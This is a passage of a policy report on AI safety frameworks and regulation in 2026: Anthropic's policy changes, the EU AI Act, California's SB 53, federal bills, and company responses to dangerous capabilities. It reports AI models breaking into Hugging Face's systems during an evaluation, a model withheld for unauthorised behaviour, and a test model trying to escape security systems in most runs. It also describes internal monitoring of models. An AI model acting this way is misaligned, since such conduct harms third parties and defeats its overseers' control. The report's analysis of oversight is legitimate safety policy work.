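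The institute also says that Anthropic removed "key tripwires" for recursive self-improvement. This claim has some merit. Since March 2025, the policy had included a lower threshold for models that could fully automate entry-level AI research. Crossing it would have required Anthropic to make a documented case that it had dealt with the risks of misaligned models. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, the company said that crossing this threshold was increasingly difficult to rule out. Version 3.4 no longer has the threshold, though regular risk reports now include much of the same analysis. The policy says it may be sensible to add earlier thresholds that call for milder measures.

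*The MisAnthropic Statement*, whose signatories include the psychologist Steven Pinker and the computer scientist Judea Pearl, says Anthropic has "quietly weakened its safety pledges". Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* attributes the statement to the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit group. Anthropic did weaken its pledges, but "quietly" unfairly describes the February change, which the company announced and explained at length.

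Both sides' arguments depend on a guess about how competitors would react to a pause. Anthropic's record gives the critics a little support, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first policy, and some companies later added similar biological-weapons classifiers. But this is weak evidence that anyone would copy a pause, because copying a document or a filter is far easier than halting a training run.

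Anthropic's argument explains why a company might refuse to stop indefinitely while others carry on, but it does not rule out promising a short, fixed delay, which would slow the company down but probably not push it off the frontier. Anthropic now has one rule of this sort. *Skynet With A Press Office* (Freedom Bunker, 2026) reports that for the first 14 days after training, a model that goes beyond the current frontier must not be used to develop later ones, except through safety work. Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days. Anthropic's own rule is again milder than the one it recommends for everyone, but this time it applies regardless of what competitors do.

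Amodei's broader defence is a "race to the top", in which a responsible company sets an example and market pressure makes others follow. He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which Anthropic practices attracted them, and that those companies then take more interest in those practices. He also says Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (quoted earlier as thezvi) replies that Anthropic's race to the top also speeds up the race to build superintelligence. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he considers even Anthropic's best practices "woefully inadequate" and argues that a company could set the same example from second place.

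Exame's *Do fim do mundo ao próximo Claude* (2026) reported that on 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei said the company would not give in to commercial pressure or politics. Later that month he announced that Anthropic had postponed training its next model by at least six weeks. The policy did not require the statement or, as far as its published terms show, the postponement. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) interpreted the company's share prospectus to mean that Anthropic would let in embedded outside evaluators but would slow down only if the industry did.

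### The threshold Anthropic met in November 2026

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told the US securities regulator that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. Eight days earlier, it had said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article that quotes the filings, reports that the company based the 10 November statement on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed from current models.

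The determination did not apply to any named model. In a safety document for Claude Mythos 5.2 published the day before, Anthropic wrote that it did not think this model met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible because the policy allows Anthropic to act on the acceleration it expects.

Because the threshold takes expectations into account, it works partly as an early warning. By the time test scores show faster progress, the research behind them has already happened. Anthropic acknowledges in its filings that it has previously noticed a significant acceleration only afterwards. Google's lower level for AI research does not take expectations into account.

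Estimates of past acceleration were close to the threshold. Anthropic's August risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. METR calculated 1.97 from figures in the private version and thought the public version understated the acceleration. In Anthropic's example, where effective scale grows ninefold in a baseline year, a factor of 1.97 would increase it about 76-fold, compared with 81-fold at the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still leaned towards thinking that the mid-July models had not crossed the threshold.

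In a wider investigation published on 5 November after 11 weeks of work, METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The 95% confidence interval was 1.5 to 2.8, so the rate could have been well below or well above the threshold. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ajeya Cotra of METR concluded from the report and the policy that the threshold appeared to have been crossed already.

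Outsiders can check much less of the forecast than of the past record. METR lists forecasts for future models among the material it could not publish because of Anthropic's redactions, and the filing omits which models the company has in mind and how much acceleration it expects. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said that revealing what drives the speedup would help others go faster too. He promised that the company would produce its own report within weeks on where it stood against the policy.

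Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) reports that the *Financial Times* described the news as Anthropic activating part of its policy. The determination activates the measures that Anthropic itself has committed to, which include security research, central records, tests of Claude's behaviour and reviewed risk reports. Some of that work was already under way, and the jailbreak-testing goal was complete, at least for biological weapons. Anthropic told the regulator that it was still "evaluating the implications".

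Under the old pledge, Anthropic would have had to show that its safeguards were adequate or stop. The new policy requires no general pause at this threshold and only recommends level 4 security. The commitments to delay could apply, because they cover a highly capable model that the company "will imminently develop". But they would apply only if Anthropic also had clear evidence that no competitor was close, or strong evidence that every competitor at or near this level had its risks under control.

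## What the law requires and what it leaves to voluntary frameworks

European and Californian law both require the largest AI developers to define danger levels for their models, but let them choose most of those levels. The numbers in the statutes mainly determine which developers have duties, and do much less to define how dangerous a model can be before its developer must act.

### Europe's AI Act

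Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm across the EU, if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that amount or learning that it will. It can then argue that its model does not pose such a risk. The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk if it used less computation, for instance because of its abilities or its number of users. These provisions can correct the threshold's errors in both directions, but each correction takes a separate decision.

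A developer of a model with systemic risk has four main duties under Article 55: to evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave; to assess and reduce the systemic risks; to report serious incidents; and to protect the model with adequate cybersecurity. These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, run its own evaluations, and require a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market.

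The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Henry Papadatos doubts that this is enough to deter companies whose spending already far exceeds their revenue.

None of these requirements specifies how much risk is too much. The Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, adds some detail. Companies that sign it agree to set measurable risk tiers in advance, defined by what a model can do. They then identify and analyse a model's risks and compare the result with the level they have defined as acceptable. If the risk is too high, they add safeguards and repeat the process.

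The Code requires every signatory to consider four risks: CBRN weapons, cyber attacks, loss of control, and harmful manipulation. Signatories must estimate both the probability and the severity of harm, though they may use words rather than numbers. They must also bring in qualified outside evaluators. Papadatos, who gave feedback on the Code while it was being written, considers these steps a clear advance on what companies were doing voluntarily, but he acknowledges that companies still decide how to divide risk into tiers and which tiers are acceptable. METR (2025) has published an example framework, drawn mainly from the Code, with placeholder sections for a developer to complete.

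Signing the Code is voluntary, but the legal duties behind it apply whether or not a company signs. A signatory can rely on the Code to show that it complies with the Act. Papadatos calls this a "presumption of conformity", although the Act reserves that phrase for companies that follow formal European standards. A company that does not sign must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means. By August 2025 the signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, so it has to work out its own way to show compliance.

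AI Frontiers points out that the Act regulates only models placed on the EU market, so a model that a company trains and uses purely for its own AI research is outside both the Act and the Code. This is a large gap, because such a model could be the first to accelerate AI research dramatically.

### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It is much narrower than SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. An analysis for the California State Assembly describes SB 53's approach as "very light-touch".

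The law covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, according to the text in AGORA's archive of AI legislation, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). This threshold is ten times the European figure. The count includes later rounds of training, so if a developer trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and then adds 3 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the law applies.

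Most of the duties fall on "large" developers, defined as those that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Smaller developers of frontier models must publish a basic report on each new model and report critical safety incidents, but civil penalties apply only to large developers.

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model in at least one of three ways:

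- giving expert-level help with a CBRN weapon;
- carrying out a cyber attack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The definition leaves out some serious harms. Ten separate attacks that each killed ten people would not meet it, because no single incident would be large enough. A cyber attack in which a person directed the model throughout would not meet it either. The definition also excludes risks from information that people could find in much the same form elsewhere.

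The law sets a minimum for h, the harm from one success in the earlier formula for expected harm, but gives no figure for P, the probability of success. "Foreseeable and material" could mean a chance of one in ten or one in ten thousand. A company has to make that judgement when it sets its own capability thresholds.

### A duty to keep one's own promises

A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including security, incident response and the use of outside assessors. One is the thresholds the company uses to identify dangerous capabilities, and these "may include multiple-tiered thresholds". California therefore permits two-tier designs like Google's but does not require them or set the level of either tier.

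Suppose two companies train equally capable models. In its framework, Company A promises extra safeguards once a model can substantially help a novice make a biological weapon. Company B promises them only once a model can help a team of trained scientists make a new one. Both models can help novices but not the scientists, and both companies release their models without the extra safeguards. Only Company A has broken the law, although the danger is the same.

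If workplace noise rules worked this way, each factory would publish its own limit and OSHA would fine it only for exceeding that limit. Workers could still compare factories, and a factory could not advertise a strict limit while ignoring it, but the rule would not guarantee any particular level of protection.

A company can also change the level. It must review its framework every year, and if it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law does not require sound reasons or advance notice. By contrast, when EPA revises a drinking-water standard, it must maintain or increase the protection of health.

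Penalties under SB 53 depend on the severity of the violation, up to a maximum of $1 million each, and only California's attorney general can sue for them. By comparison, a company with €20 billion in annual turnover could face a fine of up to €600 million under the AI Act. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that the state has no systematic way to check compliance. It predicts that enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The law protects whistleblowers, but it requires a company's framework only to describe the company's approach to outside assessment, so a company could presumably comply while using very little outside assessment.

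Some duties apply regardless of what a company has promised. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. They must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. This rule covers statements made anywhere, so a company that lied about its safeguards in a voluntary policy could break the law.

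SB 53 also has an advisory tier. Developers are "encouraged, but not required" to make disclosures that match or exceed the industry's best practices and to report incidents involving models below the compute threshold.

### Anthropic's two documents

In December 2025 Anthropic became the first major AI company to explain how it would comply with SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). It published a Frontier Compliance Framework, separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which it said would serve SB 53 and other legal requirements. Anthropic said the RSP would remain voluntary and reflect what the company thinks best practice should be, even where that "goes beyond or otherwise differs from" the law.

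The AI-safety advocate Nathan Calvin considers the compliance framework a weaker alternative to the RSP. In a list of criticisms that Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces, Calvin says the framework contains "no binding provisions whatsoever on internal deployments". The next table compares version 3.4 of the RSP with the compliance framework, as Anthropic described it in December 2025 and as SB 53 constrains it.

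| Subject | Compliance framework | RSP |
|---|---|---|
| Force | Law requires Anthropic to follow it | Anthropic's own commitment |
| Cyber attacks | Included | No threshold; Anthropic dropped the category in February 2026 |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Included | No threshold of their own |
| Chemical and biological weapons | Included | Separate thresholds for known and novel weapons |
| Sabotage by AI systems | Included, along with loss of control | A threshold |
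| Automated research | Not on Anthropic's list of the risks covered | A threshold, with conditional commitments to delay |
| Internal use | Must describe how Anthropic reviews and manages the risk | Risk reports, and delays that depend largely on competitors |
| Changes | Must publish material changes and reasons within 30 days | Anthropic sets its own terms |

The legal document covers cyber attacks, which the voluntary policy no longer treats as a category with its own threshold, but the voluntary policy covers more on automated research. Dropping cyber attacks from the legal document would be hard, because SB 53 requires a framework to address catastrophic risk, which it defines to include some cyber attacks.

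Calvin's point about internal use is harder to settle. SB 53 requires a company's framework to describe how the company reviews its safeguards before using a model extensively internally, and how it manages the resulting risks, including the risk that the model gets around oversight. A framework that ignored internal use would therefore be unlawful, but a company can describe its approach without limiting what it does. For example, a company that writes "We assess the risk before extensive internal use" has to carry out an assessment, but it doesn't have to wait until the risk is below a set level. Calvin's criticism is strongest if Anthropic's legal text contains only commitments of this kind.

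Anthropic has at least one binding legal duty, whatever its framework contains. It must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. This duty requires disclosure rather than safety, and the summaries are confidential, but they give officials information that outsiders cannot see.

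The gap between the RSP and the compliance framework was also wider in December 2025, when Anthropic created the framework. The RSP then still included the pause pledge, which would have covered even a model that Anthropic never released. Since the February rewrite, the RSP has had few firm limits on internal use. One is the 14-day delay before Anthropic uses a new frontier model to develop later ones. California could enforce that rule only if Anthropic also put it in the compliance framework.

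Zvi summarises Amodei's defence as a need for flexibility. A company still learning how to measure dangerous capabilities will want to try rules it may have to drop, and it would be reluctant to try them if each one exposed it to a lawsuit. Amodei also says Anthropic argued for a stronger version of SB 53 than the one that passed. The need for flexibility explains why a company would want a voluntary document as well as a legal one. It is a less convincing reason to leave a well-established safeguard out of the legal document, since SB 53 lets a company revise its framework at any time if it publishes its reasons.

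Anthropic praised SB 53 for ensuring that companies could not quietly abandon their commitments as competition intensified. Two months later, it openly dropped its own pause pledge. SB 53 would have allowed the same change even to a framework required by the law, because it can only prevent companies from abandoning commitments quietly.

### New York, Illinois and the White House

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (Mondaq, 2026). The governor's office announced in December 2025 that large developers would have to publish their safety protocols and report incidents within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois has also enacted a frontier-safety law, SB 315. A summary from the office of Representative Lori Trahan,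 who co-wrote the main federal bill, describes the Illinois, California and New York laws as closely related.

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called it "morally binding", but it has no legal force, so nobody can sue a company for ignoring it. This report counts it among the companies' own commitments. It could have some indirect legal effect in California, where a large developer that falsely claimed to have these controls might be making a misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk.

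### Federal bills and the fate of state law

The United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law on 2 December 2026 (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The main dispute is over pre-emption, the power of Congress to override state law. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. An executive order in December 2025 set up a task force to challenge state laws in court. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a national standard that would override burdensome state rules (Lennett, 2026, *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation*). A draft by Senator Marsha Blackburn would have replaced state rules on catastrophic risk with federal ones, according to her office.

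An executive order cannot by itself repeal a state's statute. The privacy group EPIC has made this argument against each of the administration's moves, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). SB 53 remains in force unless a court strikes it down or Congress overrides it, and under its terms federal law can override it.

The bill most likely to override it is the FRONTIER Act, which Trahan, a Democrat, introduced with the Republican Jay Obernolte on 23 July 2026. It uses the same compute threshold as SB 53 and a similar definition of catastrophic risk, but would leave companies less freedom to choose their own levels. The July *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office lists three main differences:

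- A new official in the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for company frameworks, and large developers would undergo an independent audit every year.
- The very largest developers would also have to hire a licensed verification organisation. It would judge whether their safeguards are adequate for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk.
- The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

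The verifier's benchmark and the emergency order would set two binding levels. A developer would have to meet the benchmark at all times, while the government could intervene only at the higher level, when danger was imminent. A verifier that found such a danger would have 72 hours to report it. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final order after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding.

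In return, the July bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and incident reporting. ARI objected that states would lose these powers at once, while the market for verifiers would take years to develop. During that time, companies could be free of the state rules and not yet subject to the full federal ones. ARI also criticised the ban's lack of an end date. A separate proposal from the bill's authors, covering state laws on how developers build models, would expire after three years unless Congress renewed it (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, thinks even that is too long because "three years is a lifetime in AI".

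Technology companies want one set of rules. Matt Schruers, head of the trade group CCIA, told the same panel that inconsistent state requirements are especially costly for smaller firms. This argument is weaker for SB 53, RAISE and the FRONTIER Act than for AI laws in general, because the main duties in these three fall on companies with very large revenues or budgets.

A draft bill that Anthropic was proposing to Congress leaked in October. According to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*, the bill would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent danger of harm on about the scale that SB 53 defines as catastrophic. The Commerce Department would also have to persuade a federal judge. The bill would override state rules on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports.

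The two texts use the same casualty figure for different purposes. In SB 53, a foreseeable risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries determines which dangers a company must plan for. In Anthropic's draft, the government could act only if the danger met that threshold and was also imminent. A threshold that is reasonable for starting an assessment can be far too high as a condition for government intervention.

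Anthropic had argued in a policy proposal that Congress should not override state law without a "rigorous federal regime" at least as strong as the proposal's own strongest measures. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the company said it would revise its leaked draft bill after safety advocates protested that it would make a dangerous model harder to stop. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal lobbying, said states should keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a company's ability to shut a model down. Zvi replied in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that the draft fell far short of the very strong federal standard that Anthropic had said should be a condition of pre-emption.

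Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. On 19 November Trahan proposed replacing the bill's pre-emption clause with a "floor", so that state laws more protective than the federal one would survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). She had not yet released the full text. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might proceed without him. The new version would also require disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement. The current Congress ends in early January, so the bill will probably have to be reintroduced in the next one.

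A floor can be hard to apply because it can be difficult to tell which of two laws is more protective. SB 53 requires a framework from developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The July version of the federal bill would require one from developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. A company with $600 million in revenue and $800 million in AI spending would need a framework only under California's law, while one with $100 million in revenue and $2 billion in AI spending would need one only under the federal bill. A court might have to compare the two laws duty by duty.

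### Whether law strengthens promises or thins them out

Voluntary levels can become law. GovAI says company frameworks served as a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. According to SB 53, major developers had already made such frameworks standard practice, and Anthropic endorsed the bill partly because it would formalise what many of them already did. A company with a strict voluntary policy has a commercial reason to support such laws, because they impose similar costs on its competitors.

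California turned the practice of publishing a framework and following it into a legal requirement, but it did not make the levels inside those frameworks general rules. Similarly, NIOSH's recommended noise limit led to some legal duties but never became the legal limit.

Legal liability can also have the opposite effect, by giving a company's lawyers a reason to remove any commitment the company might not keep. Anthropic's two documents fit this pattern, and so does OpenAI's decision to publish a Frontier Governance Framework for legal purposes separately from its Preparedness Framework. But two examples cannot show that liability was the cause. Anthropic gave competition and slow government action as its main reasons for weakening the RSP, the document that the law does not require it to follow.

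The fines under SB 53 are probably too small to explain much thinning by themselves. Suppose a company has a 5% chance of breaking a specific promise and the state has a 50% chance of finding out:

expected fine = 0.05 × 0.5 × $1 million = $25,000

This is negligible for a company with more than $500 million in revenue, which would probably worry more about the publicity of a lawsuit. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would set a maximum of $1 million per violation per day. For a breach lasting 100 days, the same calculation would give $2.5 million, so the incentive to write vaguely would be a hundred times as strong.

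Raising penalties without setting minimum content could therefore lead companies to put less in their documents, even as enforcement sounds more protective to the public. The federal bill's minimum requirements would limit this, because a company couldn't avoid liability by leaving out a required subject. They would do less to protect promises beyond the minimum. A separate voluntary policy may be the best outsiders can expect for those promises, provided nobody mistakes it for the legally required one.

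### What experts wanted from thresholds

Before either SB 53 or the Code existed, *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi et al., 2025) asked experts how thresholds should work. The researchers, from Oxford, GovAI and the OECD, invited 379 people in September and October 2024, and 166 took part. Participants rated their agreement with 98 statements on a five-point scale. Every question was optional, and only 116 people completed the survey.

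They generally agreed that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone. They also wanted thresholds that outsiders can verify and governments can enforce, and they worried that companies might underestimate risks to stay below a limit. SB 53 meets only part of this standard. The state can enforce a company's thresholds once they are published, but the company sets them and outsiders cannot reliably verify compliance. The EU Code comes somewhat closer because of its outside evaluators, and the FRONTIER Act would come closer still.

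The laws' use of compute largely matches what the experts agreed on. The experts disagreed about how large a role compute thresholds should play, but widely agreed that compute alone should not determine whether a risk is unacceptable. The EU and California both use compute to decide which developers have duties, and leave the judgement about risk to later assessments.

The survey gives less support to any particular two-tier design. Most participants wanted different types of threshold for different purposes, such as calling for closer scrutiny or pausing development, but they were unsure how many tiers to have. Schuett and colleagues also caution that they never asked directly whether thresholds are appropriate at all, and that their questions may have implied that thresholds are. Most invitees belonged to the OECD's network of AI policy experts, who may be more comfortable with thresholds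 than other people.

Most participants thought a company that exceeds a threshold should disclose this publicly and inform the main parties affected. They did not agree on what else the company should have to do.

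## What crossing a level does to training and release

When an AI company finds that a model has reached a dangerous capability level, it usually adds safeguards, limits who can use the model, or delays it until the safeguards are ready. It rarely abandons the model. In 2026, companies also delayed or stopped work for reasons that had little to do with capability levels, often because a model had taken unauthorised actions in testing.

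### Responses from light to heavy

The lightest response is more testing. Reaching an early-warning level, such as one of Google's alert thresholds, usually triggers it. A company may also test more if it suspects a model has reached a serious level. When OpenAI suspected this of GPT-6 Astra, it said it would work with government agencies and AI safety organisations to test the model.

Monitoring lets a model keep working while automated systems watch it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes detectors that inspect a model's internal activity and pass anything worrying to automated investigators. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system alerts staff, who have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI requires this monitoring when any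 model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, its leading model before Astra, undergoes reinforcement learning or evaluations that involve tools. The requirement works like a capability threshold, except that OpenAI defines it by comparison with an existing model instead of by a specific ability.

Companies usually add filters on requests when a model reaches the first serious level. OpenAI has strengthened its cyber filters and refusal training with each launch since February 2026, when it first treated a model as High in cyber security. Anthropic applied biological-weapons classifiers when it assigned Claude Opus 4 to such a level as a precaution. Neither company had shown that its model was dangerous. OpenAI had planned for this uncertainty by assuming that new models could pose a High risk, according to *OpenAI*, a Bloomberg Government brief (Coulton, 2025).

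Developers add checks on users at the same levels as filters, and these checks let them respond differently to different users. A request to find a flaw in a program might come from the engineer who has to repair it or from a thief. OpenAI refuses a wider range of cyber requests from accounts it assesses as higher risk, and Anthropic exempts some vetted users from its biological filters.

A limited release restricts a model, or its most dangerous functions, to selected customers. OpenAI's Critical level led to a limited release for Astra. A company can also withhold a release, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra because of how the model behaved. The heaviest response is pausing training, which delays the model and anything the company planned to build on it. Both a suspected Critical capability and security incidents have led to training pauses.

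This order is only approximate. A two-week pause in training could cost a company less than permanently withholding a product's most profitable function.

### GPT-6 Astra

In July 2026, during a cyber-security evaluation, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters on any task that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then decided case by case which work could resume. OpenAI says Astra was not involved in the break-in.

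No capability level required this response. OpenAI had not yet designated any model as Critical, and its High level requires safeguards only before release.

On 6 August, OpenAI concluded from several days of evaluations and expert assessments that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, and it announced this the next day. It also introduced isolated test environments, tighter limits on network access and stronger protection for the model's weights, and paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new standard. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* stressed that the finding was preliminary and that OpenAI had not classified the model as Critical.

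Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, "as required by the company's preparedness framework". This is nearly right, but OpenAI says the framework requires safeguards during development if a model "reaches" the Critical level. On 7 August the company only suspected that Astra had, so it applied the requirement early. The framework also lets OpenAI decide which safeguards are enough, but once the company had set a standard, pausing the work that fell short of it was an obvious way to comply.

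On 18 August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold while it did smaller-scale training and evaluations. It cited the Hugging Face incident and the preliminary evidence about Astra. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that the company denied the new measures were solely a response to the Hugging Face incident.

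In its September account, OpenAI linked the two-week pause more closely to the incident. It said the pause followed the break-in and gave the company time to strengthen its training infrastructure, though some of the paused training was Astra's own. OpenAI restarted the largest run, for future versions of Astra, on 28 August after meeting new safety and security requirements, but kept some smaller experiments on hold.

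On 1 September, OpenAI designated Astra Critical. The model had scored 100% on a public benchmark of attacks on known software flaws, but those flaws might have been in its training data. OpenAI therefore built a newer test from 20 recently disclosed flaws, on which Astra far outperformed Sol. Experts also had Astra examine a well-defended browser and operating system, where it found previously unknown flaws and produced working attacks.

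The same announcement stated that Astra's safeguards were sufficient for release. They had to cover both people misusing the model and the model taking harmful actions nobody had asked for. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get past its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for Sol. If attempts were independent, a person who tried ten times would still have a good chance of succeeding at least once:

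1 − 0.915^10 = 0.59, or 59%

Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI has other filters behind the model's refusals. But the calculation shows why a company might also want to limit who can use the dangerous functions.

OpenAI gave a small group of testers access to Astra for advanced cyber work, and planned to extend it to other defenders through the Daybreak Blue access programme. AFP (2026) reported in *OpenAI Begins Rollout of New Powerful AI Model GPT-6 Astra* that the release began on 3 September with selected customers. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI sees defensive cyber security sales as a critical source of revenue, so it also had a commercial reason to widen access.

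The next table separates what the framework required from what OpenAI chose to do.

| Measure | Main cause | Did the framework require it? |
|---|---|---|
| Pause in research tasks that could run code or reach the internet, July | Hugging Face incident | No |
| Pause in Astra work below the new security standard, 7 August | Suspected Critical capability | Nearly; the duty begins once a model reaches Critical |
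| Two-week pause in reinforcement learning, announced 18 August | Hugging Face incident and the evidence about Astra | Not for other models; arguably for Astra |
| Hold on the largest training run, until 28 August | Both | Unclear, because the run was for future versions of Astra |
| Limited access to advanced cyber functions, September | Critical designation | It required sufficient safeguards; OpenAI chose this one |

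OpenAI restarted its largest run four days before it designated Astra as Critical, and began releasing the model two days after the designation. It had responded more heavily when the evidence of danger was weaker, the reverse of what the earlier decision-theory example recommends, because the safeguards had changed as well as the evidence. In early August, OpenAI had a possibly Critical model and environments that did not meet its new standard. By September, it was surer of the danger but also believed it had the danger under control.

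A model that reaches Critical can still be trained and released, but OpenAI must first judge the safeguards sufficient. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the company's leaders can accept or reject it, and a board committee oversees the decision. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests that Astra may be the first public case of a leading laboratory slowing a model specifically over cyber concerns. OpenAI did slow the model, but the release began only 27 days after the company's first warning.

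### A model withheld for its behaviour

OpenAI halted the release of Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, on 28 September. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, OpenAI's researchers had raised safety concerns, and the company said it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour. In November, OpenAI cited the decision as an example of holding back a model that needs more time to meet its safety standards.

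The obstacle was the model's alignment (how reliably it acts as its developer intends), not a newly crossed capability level. Capability tests are a poor guide to alignment, because two models could be equally good at breaking into computers but differ in whether they stay within their instructions.

Four weeks earlier, OpenAI had called Astra its most aligned model. In a test based on the Hugging Face incident, Sol without its usual safeguards tried to break into the surrounding security systems in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. Either GPT-6.1 Astra behaved worse than its predecessor or OpenAI had raised its standard. Either way, a company could not safely assume that an update to a well-behaved model would pass.

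The Critical level may still have played an indirect part. OpenAI says that models with Astra's cyber abilities need both a very high standard of alignment and safeguards that can quickly contain misconduct. If GPT-6.1 Astra is at least as capable as Astra, a tendency to exceed its instructions would be enough to block its release, even though the same tendency might be tolerable in a weaker model.

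### One model in two versions

Anthropic has released one model as Claude Fable and Claude Mythos, two versions with different safeguards, and restricts access to Mythos. Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* reports that Anthropic announced version 5.2 of both on 9 November.

Two versions let a developer loosen the filters for vetted specialists, whose work strict filters would obstruct, without giving the general public too much help. OpenAI does something similar with Astra by giving different customers different access to one product.

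It is harder to say which level, if any, led Anthropic to offer two versions. Its Responsible Scaling Policy has had no cyber threshold since February 2026, so no cyber level in that document can have required this, though its separate framework for California does cover cyber attacks. In *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026), Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced biological attackers, but had not crossed the upper of the company's two chemical and biological thresholds. The lower threshold calls for classifiers and allows exemptions for vetted users, which could explain part of the difference between the versions, but the decision to offer both looks more like a judgement about products and customers.

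### Anthropic's postponed training run

In late November, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January. Pre-training is usually the first stage in making a model, so delaying it postpones every later stage. Smaller research projects continued.

Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks* quotes Amodei as saying that the delay was "primarily in order to give us time" to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. He described it as a precaution and said that no incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted it. He called six weeks very substantial, given how close the leading American companies are to one another. Six weeks would be half of a three-month lead.

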